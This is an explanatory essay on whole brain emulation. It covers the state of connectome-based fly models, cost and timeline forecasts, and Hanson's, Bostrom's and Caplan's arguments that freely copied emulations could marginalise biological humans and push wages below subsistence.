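# Brain emulation and the future place of human beings

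## What brain emulation is and how far it has got

Whole brain emulation, also called mind uploading, means scanning a particular brain and building a software model of it detailed enough to behave as the original would. The resulting mind is called an emulation, or an upload in older writing. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked out much of the economics of the idea, calls it an "em". No one has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. In March 2026 a company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, but neuroscientists quickly disputed the claim.

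Brain emulation attracts interest well beyond neuroscience because of its possible economic effects. A firm that emulated one good engineer could run ten thousand copies of her, given enough hardware. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, called this "copyable human capital". If copies were cheap to run, emulations might come to do most of the world's work, own most of its wealth and greatly outnumber biological humans, meaning people whose minds still run on living brains. Some of the technical claims behind that prospect follow from the definition of an emulation, while others are uncertain predictions about what neuroscience will find.

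### From scan to running model

In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard way of dividing brain emulation into steps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the steps needed as scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scan into a working model, and finding a computer able to run the model.

Scanning at this resolution destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and image each one under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images. People check the tracing, because the software sometimes splits one neuron into several or merges two into one. The result is a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons.

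To turn the map into a simulation, modellers attach equations to each neuron. In one of the simplest models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, each neuron has a voltage. Signals from excitatory neighbours raise it and signals from inhibitory neighbours lower it, by an amount that depends on the connection's strength. Between signals the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, and when it crosses a threshold the neuron fires and resets. More detailed models divide a neuron into compartments and simulate its ion channels. All these models include values, such as how strong a synapse is or how fast a cell recovers, that mostly can't be measured from a scan of dead tissue, so modellers also need recordings from living brains.

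The running model then needs a body, real or simulated. Input from the senses drives some neurons, the output of others moves the body, and the movement changes what the senses pick up next. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, thought that a human emulation without any such connection to the world "would likely go crazy or attempt suicide".

How close the match must be is partly a matter of definition. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the first survey of the field on this scale since the roadmap, keeps the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation need only match a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them because it implements the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the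 diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Convincing behaviour in situations the training data covers is therefore weak evidence that a system is an emulation.

### Copying a mind compared with designing one

Hanson compares emulating a brain to porting a program to a new machine, and designing an artificial intelligence to writing a new program. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works, so long as he understands the language it was written in. In emulation, the "language" is the behaviour of small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, each with a limited set of internal states and a limited set of ways to affect its neighbours. If researchers model each unit well enough and get the connections right, the whole should act like the original brain, even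 if none of them can explain how a brain recognises a face or drafts a contract.

An emulation would start with the scanned person's skills, memories, loyalties and faults, so no designer would have to specify what it should want. People disagree about whether it would also be conscious or would be the same person, but Hanson's economic argument depends only on it acting as that person would.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the units can be modelled "well enough". Hanson infers that good models of them must exist, since physics is local and brain states are stable against small disturbances. He grants that these models may be hard to find, and finding them is still the problem thirty-two years later.

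### Five properties of an emulation

Arguments about a world of emulations assume that people, or the emulations themselves, could copy an emulation, run it faster or slower, back it up, send it over a network, and edit it. All of these except editing follow from the fact that an emulation is software. A copy includes all the original's training, so, as Hanson points out, it needs no upbringing and can start work at once. A stored backup can replace an emulation whose hardware fails. Sending an emulation over a network takes the place of travel. Using more or less hardware makes the emulation run faster or slower, so the time it experiences, called subjective time, can differ from clock time.

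*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo that its author wrote with the help of an AI model, estimates that the state of a human-scale model would take up 3 to 5 petabytes. It estimates that running one in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are high-end AI processors. Sending 4 petabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second line would take a little under four days, which is tolerable, but running a second copy would take a second set of processors. The claim that copying is cheap can therefore refer to duplicating the file or to running the duplicate, and the argument that copying would drive down wages requires running the duplicate to be cheap.

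Speed is the most conditional of the four. Slowing an emulation down is easy, but speeding it up means spreading the work over more processors, which must exchange signals quickly enough. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed, mostly because of delays in passing messages between the chips.

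Anyone who holds an emulation's file can change a number in it from the first day, but editing it for a chosen effect, such as more patience or less grief, requires knowing what the circuits do. Porting was attractive precisely because it didn't require that knowledge. Backups make this less of an obstacle, since an experimenter could alter a copy blindly, watch what happened and restore the original. Still, a forecast of rapid and deliberate redesign assumes much more brain science than emulation itself requires, while a forecast based on choosing which people to copy assumes no more.

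### The fruit fly

Researchers have come closest to combining a wiring map, a model and a body in the adult fruit fly. A map of one female's brain, published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain) announced a complete map of a male's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Computing power is no obstacle at this size, since *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single programmable chip.

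Philip Shiu and colleagues, then at Berkeley, had put leaky integrate-and-fire units on the female map in 2024. They took the strength of each connection from the wiring and inferred from its neurotransmitter whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. When they stimulated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that drive feeding, in patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. This was a meaningful result for a model based on wiring alone, though Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silenced so that it wouldn't interfere.

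Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a simulated body. Its founder, Andregg (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* on 8 March 2026, using the graph of connections, their weights, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the simple neuron model. A video showed the simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating.

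Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), posted two days later, left out the 91% and described a more modest result. The wiring carried signals from taste neurons to feeding neurons, and from touch neurons on the antennae to the neurons that trigger grooming. The walking came instead from controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate real flies. The team modified these slightly and let a handful of the brain's output neurons steer them, choosing by hand how strongly each one affected speed or turning. A fly has over 1,000 such neurons running from brain to body. Vision came from a separate published model and had little influence on behaviour; the company called it somewhat "decorative". Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. The company warned against reading the result as proof that structure alone produces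 all of a fly's behaviour.

Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected the full 302-neuron connectome of a nematode worm to the simulated body of a fly, and trained a network between the two by deep reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error. The simulated fly walked, so a walking body is poor evidence that the brain model inside it is right. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus says that any random network connected in this way might do as well, and that without published details nobody can tell whether Eon's model does better than a random network.

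The paper's reviewers at the journal eLife supported its warning but complained that the team had not run the obvious control, a shuffled or random network in place of the worm's. One reviewer added that the worm's circuits can produce rhythms, and walking is rhythmic, so the result may not be as meaningless as the team intended. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, while Eon describes imitation learning. On either account, the leg movements came from training and not from the connectome.

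Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Kenneth Hayworth, head of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted the comment. Carboncopies, a foundation that favours emulation, says validation must test whether the model's internal dynamics match a real fly's, which a video of behaviour cannot show.

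Eon's demonstration therefore adds little to the evidence from Shiu's 2024 model that some reflex-like pathways arise from the wiring. Later work also supports this. *The cyborg fly* (2026) summarises its finding in its subtitle, "reflexes survive engineered actuators, coordination needs stand-ins".

### Mouse and human brains

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, estimated that mapping a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. His estimate relies on three advances: a gel that swells tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, a Google tracing tool that he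 credits with cutting human proofreading about eightyfold.

Schons puts the current cost of proofreading one rodent neuron at about $1,000, or $70 billion for the whole brain. An eightyfold reduction would still leave a cost of nearly $900 million, so the rest of the estimated saving has to come from methods that no one has yet used on a whole mouse brain. Elsewhere in the same essay, he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports an estimate of another 10 to 15 years. The cost per reconstructed neuron in small animals has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100, but the size of the next drop is a forecast.

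Mapping a brain's wiring is also easier than finding out what its neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, at the level of single cells and single spikes. The best efforts reach about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, and usually sample too slowly to catch individual spikes. The team expects such recording to remain infeasible for a whole mammalian brain for the foreseeable future, so modellers will have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which no one yet knows how to do reliably.

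The worm shows why the inference is hard. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but the best models of it still reproduce only basic movement. When Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the response across 23,433 pairs, signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict, because neurons also signal chemically outside their synapses. Researchers don't yet know which of these further details an emulation must include, and a scan that missed an essential one would have destroyed the brain without producing a working emulation.

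Learning is a further difficulty, because most current models hold their connections fixed and so can respond for a while but cannot form memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats the rules by which synapses change over hours and days as the critical uncertainty, since present methods can image a synapse at full resolution only once, after death. It suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would resemble a person on long-term medication, recognisable but altered in mood, learning and personality. These changes would matter to someone hoping to survive as the emulation, though perhaps not to an employer.

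A scan of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over 2,000 times the estimate for a mouse. The largest human sample mapped at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre, in which people have fully proofread 104 neurons. Schons guesses that, if work on small animals succeeds, the first human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though he allows that it might take 20 to 50 years longer. He extrapolates a cost of about $100 billion for the first human connectome alone, so the lower figure assumes that prices keep falling. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, built from data pooled across many brains. They would lack any one person's memories or professional training, and so would fall short of the emulations that most of the economic and philosophical arguments are about.

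Sandberg tried to put dates on the whole project in 2014. His model draws thousands of random scenarios and takes the arrival date in each as

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience),

the year in which the slowest of the three requirements is met. Hardware arrives when computing power per dollar, multiplied by a budget of between $1 million and $1 billion, reaches what the brain turns out to need. Serious scanning work begins at some point within 30 years and takes about a decade more. Neuroscience starts at the same time, with a much wider spread. The median date is 2064, with a quarter of the scenarios before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* credits the 2064 figure to the 2008 roadmap, but it comes from this model, and it holds only "if it ever arrives". Sandberg described the inputs as largely his own guesses.

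His model is useful mainly because it links how sudden the change would be to which requirement is met last. If hardware comes last, the first emulations are few and expensive, and animal emulations give years of warning. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come suddenly, when computers are already cheap enough to run a great many copies. Hardware came last in 56% of his scenarios. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier. If that remains true while computing gets cheaper, a sudden breakthrough becomes more likely than a gradual one.

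### Whether AI comes first

Hanson's 1994 scenario assumes, under the heading "If A.I. Is Hard", that people learn to emulate brains before they learn to build human-level intelligence by other means. In economic terms, machines may beat people at many tasks, as long as human intelligence stays productive enough that a large cut in human labour would still cause a large cut in output. An emulation would then be valuable because it supplies the one input that nothing else can replace. If loyal human-level AI were already available, he wrote, there would be hardly any point in working except for pleasure.

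Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the reverse order is more likely. Several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote parts of the simulation code for *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), posted in October. AI systems are thus already doing some of the skilled work of emulation research, while no one has yet emulated a complete fly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts AI of general human ability within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, well before Schons's date for a human emulation.

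Better AI would also speed up emulation, though perhaps not enough for emulation to arrive first. Schons doubts that the gains would multiply across the whole process, because its slowest steps are chemical and physical work on tissue. The forum memo estimates that even with superintelligent help, a human emulation would take around a year or more, and would then need tens of thousands of processors to do one person's thinking. Emulations might still arrive, but only after other software was already doing the jobs Hanson envisioned for them.

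This weakens some arguments in the wider debate more than others. The forecast that emulations in particular would make up most of the workforce depends on Hanson's condition, or at least on emulations being cheaper than rival AI for a good share of jobs. So do detailed pictures of a society of emulated people. The wage argument depends on it only partly, because any cheap, copyable substitute for human labour would put downward pressure on human wages, whether or not it began as a scan. The question of whether property would protect people who can no longer earn arises with either kind of competitor. So do the arguments that competition among copyable minds would select for traits unlike ours, or eliminate consciousness and enjoyment. Whether a world run by emulations would be a loss depends on what such a world would contain, whichever technology came first.

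## What it would mean for human-centred civilisation to become marginal

Civilisation today centres on human beings in at least four ways. The economy needs human labour. Humans hold nearly all wealth and power. Courts, schools and parliaments exist to meet human needs and work at a pace people can follow. People make culture for other people. A world of emulations could lose some or all of these, and people who disagree about whether humans would be "marginal" in it often have different ones in mind.

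### Labour, wealth, pace and culture

Hanson expects humans to lose their work first. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that all humans would soon have to retire, but that collectively they would be rich and quickly get richer. Humans could instead keep their work and lose their wealth. Serfs, for example, did much of the work of medieval Europe but owned little. In 1994 Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers because early emulations would lack ordinary bodies, so emulations could conceivably own buildings that humans still clean.

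Differences in speed could also make humans marginal. In Hanson's 2016 book The Age of Em, as summarised in its *Introduction*, the typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain. A majority shareholder who slept for eight hours would wake to find that her company's managers had lived through eleven months. She would still own the company, and the law might still protect her, but she could hardly supervise it. Hanson also thinks that one vote per emulation wouldn't work when speeds differ so much, but that weighting votes by speed might. If humans voted under that rule, a typical emulation would have about a thousand votes to each human's one.

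Humans could lose their central place in culture while keeping their property and even their jobs. Hanson wrote in 1994 that if most uploads ran fast, they would tell history from their own point of view, one that "cares little about how many times the earth spins". Culture could also be the last area where humans remained central. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* describes an extreme case in which everyone who still works provides something people want specifically from a human, such as a musical or athletic performance.

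Losing one of the four may still make it easier to lose another. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which is about AI rather than emulations, argues that powerful people would have less incentive to care about the rest of humanity once they no longer needed its labour. For example, a government funded by income tax has a practical reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, which it would lose if its revenue came from server farms instead.

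### Dying out and dwindling

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) distinguishes two senses in which rivals can outcompete a group. In the first, they gradually acquire its resources until it has none left and dies out, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. In the second, the group may survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but it makes up a shrinking fraction of the population and controls a shrinking fraction of the wealth.

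In Bostrom's scenario, "eudaemonic agents" lose out to rivals. Eudaemonic agents are minds that stay conscious and still do some things for their own sake, such as joking, playing games or making music, while their rivals have given all that up in order to compete. He argues that nobody has good grounds for being confident that the rivals won't win, though he doesn't predict that they will. Both humans and emulations could be eudaemonic agents, because in his view it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

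He calls dwindling a disaster even if the survivors keep everything they own. The rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to more meaningful use. Enforcing property rights would protect only what the eudaemonic agents already had, and more efficient rivals would get to most of the unclaimed universe first.

Hanson had described a similar outcome ten years earlier, with much less alarm. He wrote that people who don't want to be among the highly copied should get used to the idea of their descendants holding a declining fraction of wealth and population, "of leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". That lineage could include people who become emulations and then decline to make copies, and would certainly include everyone who remained biological.

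An example with invented numbers shows how a lineage can be both rich and marginal. Humans start with 90 units of wealth and emulations with 10. In each period human wealth doubles and emulation wealth quadruples.

| Periods elapsed | Human wealth | Emulation wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 2 | 360 | 160 | 69% |
| 3 | 720 | 640 | 53% |
| 4 | 1,440 | 2,560 | 36% |
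| 5 | 2,880 | 10,240 | 22% |

After *n* periods the human share of wealth is 9/(9 + 2ⁿ). After five periods humans are 32 times richer than when they started and own about 22 per cent of all wealth. After ten they are 1,024 times richer and own less than 1 per cent, although nobody has taken anything from them.

Whether people should mind having a smaller share of wealth depends partly on what they want the wealth for. If prices hold steady, the food and medicine a family can buy depend on how much wealth it has. Its ability to get things that go to the highest bidder, such as land in a particular place or influence over a government, depends much more on how its wealth compares with everyone else's.

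The table also omits how rich humans would have become without the emulations, and Bostrom's complaint depends on that. If their wealth would have grown only tenfold in the same five periods, the emulations have made them better off, and Bostrom could welcome that. His stated aim is to maximise the resources that eudaemonic agents hold, and later in the same paper he allows that non-eudaemonic agents who reduce the eudaemonic fraction could still be beneficial if they increase total resources. But if human wealth would have grown a hundredfold, humans have missed out on about two-thirds of what they could have had, even while growing 32 times richer. So a falling share isn't enough, by itself, for Bostrom's disaster. The rivals must also be using resources that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have had, and using them for something worth less. That becomes more likely in the very long run,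 when someone owns all the matter within reach and one group can expand only at another's expense.

### Sidelined, or comfortably retired

In Hanson's book, biological humans live far from the emulations' cities, "mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments". Hanson compares them to foragers and subsistence farmers in the industrial world. He thinks most humans would be materially better off but have a far smaller share of influence than they do now.

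Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, had already agreed with this forecast while objecting to almost all of its wording. In 2011 Hanson summed up a conversation between them by saying that the tiny fraction of future humans who were not robots might keep a high standard of living, but that most creatures recognisably descended from us would live near subsistence. Caplan reworded this in Econlib (2011) to say that humans would go on consuming well above subsistence, while the intelligent machines that vastly outnumbered them would earn only enough to subsist. His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, who thought that growing populations make people richer, and Thomas Malthus, who thought that population growth keeps workers poor.

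Caplan reviewed the book for Econlib and called Hanson's definition of "marginalized" bizarre. He argued that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginal, even if none of them ran a company. He added that robots would dominate humans no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders. Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that people at his talks complained about humans leaving the centre of the action even when they understood that humans could own most of the new economy for a while, and that he had used the words such people use. In Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, Caplan called their concerns silly and asked whether anyone should feel bad for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't personally assemble cars.

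Caplan has a point about the word "marginalised". It suggests poverty, and Hanson's comparison with foragers encourages that reading, because foragers own almost none of the industrial world. But Caplan's 90 per cent describes a single moment, and the humans in the table also start with 90 per cent. General Motors' shareholders would have reason for concern if the workers were steadily acquiring the company, and Hanson's "for a while" allows for a similar decline in humans' share. The two economists also disagree about what would happen. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that the fraction of income humans control would slowly fall. Caplan expects emulations to be slaves who own nothing, which would leave humans with all the wealth.

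They also disagree about who counts. Hanson uses "your descendants" to mean mostly emulations, while Caplan means biological humans and doubts that a simulation would be conscious at all. If Caplan is right about consciousness, Hanson's world is a rich human society with extremely good machines and no poor emulated workers. If he is wrong, most of the people in that world work hard for bare subsistence, and only a small minority have "a comfortable retirement".

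The same disagreement explains Caplan's complaint that the book says very little about biological humans. Hanson replied that very little happens to them during the age of emulations, which may last only a year or two of calendar time. Caplan found this bizarre, since on Hanson's own account they become extremely rich almost overnight and live in leisure. This raises fair questions about how happy they would be, how many children they would have and what would happen to religion. But a great deal could happen to these people without their having much effect on the rest of the world. Hanson's finding so little to write about them is one of the clearest illustrations of cultural marginality in the exchange.

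How people describe the forecast affects what they would do about it. Calling it a "comfortable retirement" leads them to ask whether everyone has a pension. Hanson urges that everyone have assets or insurance in advance, because humans could be rich collectively while those with only their wages were destitute. Describing humans as "sidelined" leads people to ask whether to allow free copying at all, since a pension wouldn't address an objection to losing control.

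### The argument in seven premises

The full case that emulations would make human-centred civilisation marginal, and that this would be bad, runs roughly as follows.

1. Researchers learn to make emulations that are cheap enough to compete with human workers.
2. People, or the emulations themselves, copy them freely.
3. Competition from the copies pushes wages below what a biological human needs to live.
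4. Human wealth and power then shrink as a share of the total, or others take them.
5. Emulations change until they are no longer much like the people whose brains were scanned.
6. The changed emulations neglect human interests.
7. The result is a loss compared with what would otherwise have happened.

Several of the conclusions depend on only some of the premises, so one false premise would not necessarily undermine them all.

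If premise 1 fails, the forecast about emulations fails too, though some other cheap, copyable worker could still make premises 3 and 4 true. If premise 2 fails, perhaps because governments restrict copying, emulation might do little more than let some people live longer and travel by data cable. Hanson thought national bans would only delay the change, because without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would go ahead.

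Premise 3 could fail if people kept paying for human performers, as in Forethought's limiting case. Hanson thinks emulations threaten a wider range of jobs than ordinary machines do, because they are so similar to humans that an emulation better at some jobs would probably be better at most. But even if he is wrong and human wages hold up, the human share of wealth could still fall, since nothing in the table depends on wages. Refuting premise 3 would therefore show that human labour would still be needed, but not that humans would remain predominant.

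Premise 4 contains two claims with different consequences. If others take human property, biological humans suffer whether or not the emulations have changed, since ordinary human greed would be a sufficient motive. If the human share only shrinks, owners may live well for a long time. If both claims are false, as in Caplan's version, humans lose their jobs but little else. It would then matter much less to humans whether the emulations cared about them. But if the emulations were conscious, their enslavement would be the gravest moral problem in that world.

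Caplan thinks the failure of premise 5 would be bad news, even though emulations that stayed like us would presumably go on caring about us. In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* he predicts that humans would stay in charge of robot-like emulations, but that psychologically human-like ones would probably do terrible things to the first humans they met. He expects the robot-like kind, because he thinks employers would choose docile people to copy. Hanson disputes this in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, arguing that docility and slavery aren't especially productive today. Whichever of them is right about the workers, showing that emulations would change is not enough to support premise 6, because it also matters which traits they would lose.

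If premise 6 fails, humans might still live well among minds that were fond of them, even if they could not earn, owned only a sliver of the world and played no part in its culture. The lost opportunity Bostrom describes could still occur, because it depends on what the winners do with their resources rather than how they treat the losers.

If premise 7 is false, that would not affect any of the factual predictions. Human civilisation would still become marginal, but the world might be no worse for it. Hanson ends the summary of his book by claiming that, to most emulations, "it seems good to be an em". If he is right, and emulations are conscious, then any loss to biological humans has to be weighed against the lives of billions or perhaps trillions of emulations who are glad to be alive.

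## Why copying minds could push wages below what a human needs

Hanson's argument that emulations would drive wages down begins with a contract lawyer who is already an emulation. Someone has offered to pay for a copy of her. To keep the case simple, Hanson supposes that she doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She will keep her job, her spouse and any painting she owns, and the copy will start with none of these.

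He thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to have a life worth living. The copy will be a trained lawyer from its first moment, so whether its life is worth living depends largely on whether a lawyer's wage, plus interest on any money it starts with, covers some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can start without a gift, borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan from its earnings and still be glad to exist.

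A real lawyer would care whether she had copies. She might enjoy their company and dislike competing with them. Those feelings would raise or lower the income at which she would agree to a copy, but she would still agree at some income.

### How a few people set the wage for a whole trade

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year. Most emulated lawyers agree to be copied only while the pay is above $80,000, but a handful agree at anything above $20,000. At first they all make copies, and pay falls as more lawyers compete for the work. Most stop when it reaches $80,000, but the handful continue, as do their copies, who have the same preferences. They stop only when pay has fallen to about $20,000. By then there are more lawyers than ever, but many of the original ones have left the trade, and a large fraction of those remaining may be copies of one person.

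Ordinarily, employers who offer too little run out of applicants, because each willing person can fill only one job. Copying removes that limit. If one lawyer will work for very low pay, copies of that lawyer can fill any number of jobs, so the typical lawyer's reluctance to accept such pay no longer keeps wages up.

One willing lawyer would not be enough, though, because if she had no rivals at that price, she and her copies could agree to limit their numbers and charge slightly less than the next cheapest lawyer. Hanson says in a footnote that there must be enough such emulations that they can't effectively conspire to keep wages high. In practice that means at least two competing copy clans, each consisting of all the emulations descended from one scanned person.

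Loans speed up the copying of emulations. Without them, copies would multiply only as fast as emulations could save or patrons could give. A lender has a reason to fund another copy whenever they expect it to earn more than its living costs and repayments. The remaining limits are how fast factories can build hardware and firms can absorb new staff. Investors will also fund copies to learn trades that no emulation yet knows, if the pay is high enough to cover the cost of learning them.

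Hanson acknowledges that some things could slow the copies' takeover of jobs. People learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, which takes time, and a million copies of one mind may do badly at work that needs a variety of ideas. He thinks sameness could help in a trade like contract law, because a large group of standard workers can build a reputation. These points affect how quickly wages fall and in which trades first, but they give no reason to expect wages to stop falling at a level that meets a biological human's needs.

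### What the wage would have to cover

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson broke the resulting wage into three parts. As a formula it is

w = h + T/N + c,

where *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one emulation, *T* is the cost of training an emulation for the job, *N* is the number of copies who share that training, and *c* is the extra pay needed to persuade two good workers to compete for the same kind of job. The last term is there because a clan that expects a rival to undercut it down to bare running costs has no reason to enter the trade.

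With invented figures in dollars a year, the wage comes out as follows.

| | Starting case | Hardware at half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and running costs | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Training: 100,000 shared by 10,000 copies | 10 | 10 |
| Premium for competing | 500 | 500 |
| Wage | 3,510 | 2,010 |

A human in a rich city who needs $12,000 a year for food, rent and medicine could cover 29 per cent of that with the first wage and 17 per cent with the second. Someone living very frugally elsewhere on $3,000 a year could survive on the first wage but not the second. Even a wage that starts above what humans need may not stay there, because the cost of hardware falls while human needs stay roughly the same.

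Training adds almost nothing to the total because so many copies share its cost. If the trade needed only ten workers, each would have to recover $10,000 of that cost a year, and the wage would be $13,500. The higher wage wouldn't help a human competitor, who would have to recover the whole cost of the same training alone.

Hardware is by far the largest part of the wage, and the $3,000 is extremely optimistic by present standards. The forum memo discussed earlier estimated that one human emulation would need at least 10,000 high-end processors. Even at an illustrative rent of a dollar an hour each, that comes to about $88 million a year. The cost would have to halve about fifteen times to reach $3,000, which would take thirty years if it halved every two. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster, about thirteenfold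 a year since 2023. At that rate, the cost of an emulation would reach $3,000 in four years. But a smaller or better-designed AI model can reach the same score more cheaply, while an emulation has to keep running the same brain. The first emulations would therefore threaten wages only if they arrived after computing had become very cheap.

### Why Malthus was wrong for two centuries

Malthus argued in 1798 that whenever wages rose, workers would raise more surviving children, whose competition would push wages back down. But incomes have risen enormously since then. Bostrom explains that average income rises when the economy grows faster than the population, as it has for about two centuries.

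Population growth has been slow for two reasons. A couple can have at most about one child a year, who then takes well over a decade to grow up, and most people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom thinks the second limit is temporary and exists because human desires evolved before birth control. Given enough time, groups that want large families would make up more of the population. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, have averaged about nine children per woman. But this change takes many generations, and Hanson expected the economy to grow faster than human births could increase the population.

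Emulations would remove the biological restraint on population growth. A copy is an adult as soon as it starts running, and Bostrom puts the potential doubling time of a freely copying population at days or less. If an economy doubled every year, far faster than any in history, while its population doubled every month, income per head would fall to less than a two-thousandth of its starting level in the first year, unless people ran out of money to make copies first. In Bostrom's account they would, so average income would settle at a level too low to allow frequent copying.

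He adds that a government could not fix this with a guaranteed income if it let people copy themselves without limit. Paying a million emulations $10,000 a year each costs $10 billion. After their population doubles fourteen times, it costs $164 trillion a year, more than the world now produces in that time. Even colonising space at the speed of light wouldn't help for long, because the territory within reach grows only with the square of time.

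Caplan accepts this step, and his slogan included "Malthus for robots", although in Econlib he calls the Malthusian model a "colossal failure" for biological humans. He dislikes Hanson's attempt to reassure readers by pointing out that near-subsistence pay was normal for most of history, and in Econlib (2016) he lists it among the reassurances that backfire.

The historical comparison is less reassuring for biological humans than for emulations. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that wages in an all-human population have a floor. When pay falls below what keeps people alive, some die, labour becomes scarcer and pay recovers. If machines can replace people completely, the floor becomes the cost of running a machine, and wages can stay too low for any human to live on indefinitely. Barnett is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning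 AI that can do every human job, but the point applies equally to emulations.

### Machines that raise wages before they lower them

Two centuries of machinery have mostly made human labour more valuable, so an argument that emulations would do the opposite has to explain what changes. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a model in which the same falling price of computers first raises wages and then cuts them. Output is

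Y = A L^α K^β M^γ,

where *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, including education. The exponents set how strongly output responds to each input. Because the inputs multiply one another, adding computers makes each worker more productive. Economists call such inputs complements.

Hanson then splits labour into two parts:

L = H + U.

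*H* is human labour and *U* is labour by machines intelligent enough to replace people, which would include emulations. The plus sign makes humans and these machines perfect substitutes. In a competitive market, workers earn what one more unit of labour adds to output, so as long as *U* is zero, the human wage is αY/H, which rises with output per person.

Investors build no machine workers at first because computers cost too much. Someone who buys a computer at price *P* gives up the interest on that money and also loses value as newer machines get cheaper. To be worth buying, the computer must earn

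(I − P′/P) P

a year, where *I* is the interest rate and P′/P is the yearly rate at which the price changes, a negative number when prices are falling. The switch comes when a human's wage reaches that figure:

αY/H = (I − P′/P) P.

The left side of the equation rises as the economy grows and the right side falls as computers get cheaper, so the two eventually meet. Investors then build machine workers until the workers earn no more than other computers. From that point the right side sets the human wage, which falls along with the price of computers.

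Suppose, again with invented numbers, that interest is 5 per cent and computer prices halve every two years, or fall by roughly 35 per cent a year. A machine must then earn about 40 per cent of its price annually. If people earn $50,000 a year, nobody will build a machine worker that costs $200,000, because it would need to earn $80,000 a year. At $125,000 it becomes worthwhile. Two years later the machine costs $62,500 and the human wage is $25,000. After ten years the wage is about $1,560. A rapid and continuing rise in interest rates could offset the fall, but Hanson expects rates to stay constant once growth settles at a steady pace, much faster than today's.

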